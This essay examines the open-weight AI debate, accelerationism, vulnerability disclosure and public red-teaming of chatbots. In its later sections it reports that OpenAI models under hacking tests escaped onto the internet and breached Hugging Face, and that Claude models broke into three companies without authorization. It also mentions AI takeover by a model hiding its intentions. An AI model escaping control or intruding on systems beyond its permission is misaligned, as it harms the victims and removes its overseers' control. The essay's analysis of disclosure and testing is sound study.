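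Himanen's hackers, who keep their own hours, would find e/acc exhausting. Verdon worked on the *Notes* in what he expected to be his last two weeks of vacation for at least ten years, because he was about to start a chip company, Extropic. Bayeslord did share Himanen's dislike of the Protestant ethic, but he applied the term to effective altruists, who in his view feel guilty for existing and obliged to give back. "I don't want to live that way," he said. What he was rejecting is close to the caring that Himanen asks of hackers. (Verdon does say that he argues with his opponents partly out of empathy, and that people write to tell him his optimism got them out of a depression.)

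A company can also accelerate AI development in secret. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. Such models advance the technology, but outsiders can't take them apart.

Openness may even slow progress at the frontier. Dean Ball of OpenAI has called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they cut the profits that would fund the next model, and he half-jokingly expressed surprise that accelerationists support them. The legal scholar Zheng Ge quotes Ball in Huxiu's *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), a Chinese interview about the American reaction to Kimi K3. Zheng takes the remark as a sign that "acceleration" in Silicon Valley means faster returns on capital rather than a faster spread of knowledge. He accepts that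 cheap open models may slow spending by the leading labs. But he says that steam and electricity raised growth mostly by spreading through the economy, and that open models help AI spread faster.

An accelerationist who agrees with Ball has a reason to oppose open weights. Verdon supports them because he thinks the greatest danger is that one company or country gets far ahead and dominates the rest. That argument doesn't depend on his claims about thermodynamics.

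### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded to Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 with an essay called "My techno-optimism." He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but thought its direction matters as well as its speed. He proposed d/acc, in which the d can stand for defense, decentralization or differential. This means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. When defense is easy, people have less need for a powerful ruler to keep them safe.

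Hsu suggested to Verdon that his opponents would accept as much variety as possible, provided the risk of catastrophe stayed low. Verdon replied, unconvincingly, that nobody can make that trade, because disruptive inventions also come from the extremes. But good and bad surprises lie at opposite extremes, and people often limit the bad ones without giving up the good ones. A homeowner who buys fire insurance keeps the chance that the house will rise in value. Better vaccines would likewise limit the harm from an engineered virus without stopping anybody's research. Verdon does have a point about some research, which is both useful and dangerous.

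Buterin restated the idea in January 2025, in "d/acc: one year later." He wanted legal liability for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he would add a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would cover all such chips or none, so no government could exempt its own. This is an ingenious way to try to pause AI without giving anyone an advantage, but it is hard to reconcile with the Hands-On Imperative, because the owner of a large computer could use it only while all three bodies agreed.

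### Accelerationists in Washington

Powerful people now use the movement's rhetoric of revolt. Verdon told Hsu's colleague, "we won, right? At least for now," and told Hsu that he was aligned with the Trump administration and thought its AI policy was good so far.

In April, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) set out Andreessen Horowitz's policy in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. They want lawmakers to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate its development, and to spare open-source developers liability for what other people do with their models. They also warn against "bans in disguise," such as a rule that developers must be able to revoke a license, which open-source developers by definition cannot do. These positions fit the hackers' wish to build without asking permission. But Ramaswamy and Perault also want the government to consider open tools when it buys software,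 pay for research and set up an institute that offers startups affordable computing. Levy's hackers, who mistrusted authority, did not ask for this kind of government support. Ramaswamy and Perault also worry that 80 percent of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, and they hope to put American values at the center of AI.

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation to control the pace of AI. VandeHei and Allen say the plan includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next. The government could also block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture," meaning that large firms get rules they can afford and their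 smaller rivals can't. He reasons that the costs are fixed. If compliance cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a startup with $10 million in sales would spend all of its revenue.

Sacks had made the charge before. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) called the charge convenient for "the accelerationists in the White House" and judged Amodei's fears sincere. Sacks allowed in March that Anthropic's motive might be ideological, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). But sincere people can write rules that protect large companies. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei thinks regulation can either protect large companies or restrain corporate power, depending on its content.

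Sacks wants to protect the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses make for themselves, which a law limited to the largest models would not affect. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, which people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. Those advocates would therefore not accept an exemption that satisfied Sacks.

Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, argued in "Effective obfuscation" (2023) that effective altruism and e/acc both offer a superficial philosophical justification for what the industry already wanted to do. Her argument fits the Andreessen Horowitz paper, whose proposals would help companies the firm might invest in and don't depend on e/acc's claims about thermodynamics. It fits Verdon less well, since he gave up a secure career in quantum computing and at first published without using his real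 name.

Zheng makes a related complaint that accelerationists and effective altruists both want a small elite to decide about technology without democratic deliberation. Yet he agrees with Sacks about safety rules. He compares them to Britain's Red Flag Act, which required someone carrying a flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. He says the act really protected the carriage trade. In August he accused Amodei of "selective deceleration," because the restrictions Amodei then wanted fell almost entirely on Chinese companies and open models. The November plan weakens that charge because it would also bind Anthropic, and Amodei says the company has already delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks.

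The accelerationists' broader reply to their critics is that safety rules themselves concentrate power. As Hsu put it to Verdon, a government that wanted to prevent dangerous AI would have to stop everyone from building it, because if even Singapore carried on, it would win. Only a world government could do that, and whoever ran it could control the rest of humanity. Verdon added that such an office would attract the people who should not hold it.

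This is a serious objection to a permanent worldwide ban, but audits of a few American companies fall far short of that. Accelerationists can fairly answer that some safety advocates want to go much further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. An agreement between two governments would need a lot of verification, but it would not be a world government.

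Government restraint alone does not spread power out. Verdon told Hsu's colleague that he no longer wants pure decentralization and might accept some regulation of AI, though none for now. In 2023, Bayeslord said that AI would become more centralized over the next couple of years if better models needed a lot more computing power. The largest models have needed far more since then, and only a handful of companies can afford to train them.

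## Publishing flaws and testing models: whether openness makes AI safer

People who cannot afford to train a large model can still look for its flaws. Security researchers tested other people's software long before chatbots existed, and many believe that finding and publishing flaws makes everyone safer. The signatories of the July 2026 letter apply the same idea to open-weight models. Whether the idea holds for these models depends mostly on what anyone can do about a flaw once it is found.

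### Full disclosure and the 90-day deadline

In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2007) argues that software companies treat flaws as a publicity problem because flaws hurt customers much more than the company. When researchers reported flaws privately, companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Later, researchers announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, and companies called it "theoretical." By Schneier's account, companies started fixing flaws only when researchers published all the details at once, a practice called full disclosure. His argument gives an economic reason for the hackers' mistrust of authority.

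Companies hated full disclosure. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called it "information anarchy" (Schneier, 2001, *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*). Researchers and companies eventually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the maker about a flaw first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Schneier accepts this, but thinks it works only because the researcher could still publish everything.

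Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix the flaws it reports. Willis (2025) kept that deadline but added an announcement of each report within about a week, because a fix often has to pass through several companies before it reaches anyone's phone. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) lists the maker, product and deadline for each report. Apple has until January 28, 2027, to fix several flaws reported on October 30, 2026. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws under the company's rules.

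The programmer Eric Raymond argued for having many testers. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, he tried to explain why Linux had so few bugs even though Linus Torvalds sometimes released more than one version a day. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," Raymond wrote. People often credit the line to Torvalds because Raymond named it Linus's Law. Torvalds corrected an earlier version, saying that one person usually finds a problem and somebody else understands it, and that finding it is harder.

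Raymond reasons that each user stresses a program in a different way, so more users find more bugs. His evidence is weaker, because he argues that Linux would have collapsed if the law were false, but it might have held up for other reasons. People can also publish code that hardly anyone reads. The Heartbleed flaw remained in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption program used across the web, for about two years before researchers found it in 2014.

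### Amateurs at DEF CON

In August 2023, at the hacker convention DEF CON in Las Vegas, two nonprofits and the AI Village, a group of hackers and data scientists, let the public red-team language models from eight companies. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. The White House post *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called it the first public event of its kind. According to the organizers' figures in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people had 17,469 conversations with the models over two and a half days. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible, such as getting a model to do a sum wrong.

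The contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging, according to ITPro Today. Judges accepted 76 percent of the attempts to elicit faulty math and 61 percent of those to elicit invented geography, but only 20 percent of those to get a chatbot to excuse abuses such as forced child labor. Contestants chose what to submit, about one attempt for every six or seven conversations, so these percentages do not measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

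A professional team looking for clever attacks might have overlooked the most useful finding. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the biggest producer of iron affected the world economy. Qatar is not the biggest producer, but the chatbot replied that it had large reserves of ore. Rumman Chowdhury, who helped write the report on the event, concluded that companies should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs. The finding is good evidence for Raymond's view that a varied crowd notices more.

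The organizers of the DEF CON 31 red-teaming challenge wanted an alternative to private tests in which a model's maker also decides what counts as passing. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces their summary. Full disclosure is supposed to work by letting the public put pressure on individual makers, but the data the organizers analyzed did not record which company's model had produced each answer, so the public learned only about chatbots in general. The 2024 event came closer to full disclosure. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the organizers asked contestants to report flaws missing from the model card, the document that describes how a model is meant to behave.

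Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, studied why people do this. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, they interviewed 28 people, starting with those most active in posting such tests online. Their jobs ranged from associate professor to inventory worker at a weed farm. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Some hoped to get hired. Others were worried, including one who wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have AI under control.

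They resembled the hackers around the TX-0. They posted what they found for others to improve, and several took care to say which ideas were not theirs. Anyone could join in, because a chatbot takes instructions in plain English. But Inie and colleagues recruited people who shared their work openly, and defined red-teaming partly by its lack of malice. Their study therefore cannot show how many people attack models for worse reasons, or what strangers did with the posts. Only one interviewee mentioned a complaint about publicizing the attacks.

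### Permission to test

Testing a closed model usually requires an account, which the company can take away. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies and found that the terms of service generally forbade the tests needed to find a model's worst faults. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. They could find an appeals process at only three of the seven companies. Their description of how this affects researchers comes from informal talks with colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

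Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbor, is not to suspend those testers' accounts. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid harming users. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for testers, to keep companies from favoring friendly ones. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, and Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to give up that right.

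OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to research on weaknesses in its models and academic work on their safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. Anthropic runs a bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programs. Participants must register with a HackerOne address and label their traffic. These requirements help distinguish testers from attackers, a practical problem for any safe harbor.

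An argument in October 2026 was about AI agents that had breached Anthropic's business systems. The agents belonged to Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools and was working under Anthropic's bug bounty. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, wrote that the agents got in through software Anthropic had bought from other companies. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), drawing on the Washington Post, reports that the agents reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. They did not reach the models' weights or customers' conversations with the models.

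Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said that Cathedral had not fully followed the program's rules, had not accurately disclosed everything it did inside the systems, and had exaggerated the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to private data to an absolute minimum, as good practice requires. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

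Cathedral may well have both found a serious flaw and broken the rules. Longpre and colleagues propose rules that would require a tester who comes across private data to stop, report it and delete any copies. An independent party should decide whether Cathedral did the equivalent, because Anthropic is judging a test that embarrassed it and Cathedral sells the kind of product it was demonstrating.

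### Flaws that nobody can patch

Cathedral had found an ordinary software flaw. The supplier fixed it, and Anthropic switched the software back on. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why publishing such a flaw tends to work out well. Attackers could probably have found the flaw on their own. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and most computers install it automatically.

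These advantages are often absent in cases of AI misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which is useful and which no company can patch. A program that detected fake voices might have to monitor everybody's calls. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, though they leave out its other benefits.

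Shevlane and Dafoe also use an example from locks. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a weakness in the systems that let one master key open every door in a building. The only complete remedy was to replace the system, and locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible. Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, defended him, pointing out that locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century. By Shevlane and Dafoe's own reasoning, this prior knowledge counts in favor of publishing, which is more dangerous when attackers do not already know the technique. Most competent burglars learned little from Blaze, and landlords could now decide whether the convenience of a master key was worth the risk.

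Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research such as new models and methods. A report of a fault in a closed model is more like a report of a software flaw, because the developer can change the model on its own servers for every user. Testers interviewed by Inie and colleagues found that an attack that worked one day might fail the next. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but the old copies stay as they were. People who run ordinary software usually want the patch because the flaw exposes them, but someone who downloaded a model to commit crimes doesn't want its safeguards repaired.

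Open weights make faults easier to find. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers liked testing Meta's Llama models because they could run them on their own machines and nobody could close their accounts. But when anyone can download a model, fixing a fault in every copy is usually harder than finding it, the opposite of what Torvalds thought about bugs.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The July letter, which NVIDIA published, admits that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still maintains that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity." It argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones their attackers use.

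They had an example from earlier that month. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal data and credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Five days later, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the attack came from OpenAI models that had escaped onto the internet while the company was testing their hacking ability with their usual refusals turned down.

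Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. Its staff first tried commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. These models blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines, so they did not have to send stolen credentials to another company. They finished in hours what would usually take days.

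Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, writes that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using the Chinese model GLM-5.2. By the company's account, its monitoring system had already caught the intrusion, and GLM-5.2 helped with the investigation. Hugging Face also says its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

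The attack came from closed models, so keeping weights private had not prevented it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes from this, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), that restricting what defenders can use gains almost nothing if the attacker is a government, an insider or a laboratory that has switched off its own safeguards. But most criminals are none of these, and the firm accepts that closed weights make things harder for less capable attackers. It would prefer companies to give accountable professionals fuller access to hosted models. That would have helped Hugging Face if it had arranged access beforehand, although it would still have had to send its logs outside its own machines.

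OpenAI's disclosure also had some of the benefit Schneier describes. It prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered the letter in a statement for Anthropic. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he does not accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while producing and distributing a defense would take years even if all went well. Shevlane and Dafoe worried about this situation too, since a vaccine is much harder to distribute than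 a software update.

Amodei wants developers to put every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, through mandatory safety tests before release, and to use the results to judge how risky open models are. This is more sensible than assuming the answer, as the signatories nearly do. Mandatory testing would also suit Anthropic, which sells closed models, much as open models suit Nvidia. Amodei would exempt less capable models. Mishcon de Reya agree with that structure but think AI companies should not set the threshold alone.

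Amodei says little about what should happen when an open model fails a test. A company can offer a risky closed model to a few customers and watch how they use it, but it has no such control over weights that anyone can download. He mentions research on training methods that might make open models safer. Unless those methods work, a strict test would amount to a ban on some of the best open models. The tests would also have to be global, and he hopes China would cooperate because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

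If Raymond's maxim is right that a large crowd finds faults a small team misses, some of a model's worst faults will come to light only after its release, which is a problem for both sides. Open weights attract more testers, but when those testers find a fault, the developer can only warn people, whereas the developer of a closed model can still withdraw it.

### How much warning the lag gives

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks there will be time to react to dangerous open models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he puts the best open models about six months behind the closed frontier. If the leading companies learn to make their models safe, people can use those models to prepare during the six months before an equally capable open model appears. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking, but thinks governments will step in long before the internet collapses.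 He would rather save political goodwill for the risk of AI takeover, in which a capable AI would hide its intentions and give no warning, than use it to campaign for a ban now.

Open models may be less than six months behind the closed ones that attacked Hugging Face. According to Perrigo, many people put the gap at three to six months. If those estimates are right and the gap is counted from July, anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking by about January 2027. Companies' internal models may be further ahead, but that gives the public more warning only if the companies disclose what those models can do.

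Alexander's argument works better for hacking than for biology. After a serious hack, a ban could stop the release of stronger open models. The model the hackers used would still be available, but it would become less dangerous as companies patched their systems. After an engineered outbreak, the model would also still be available, and a vaccine might be years away. Alexander expects small attacks to come first, since AI should make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. He concedes that bioterrorist attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be none between those two stages.
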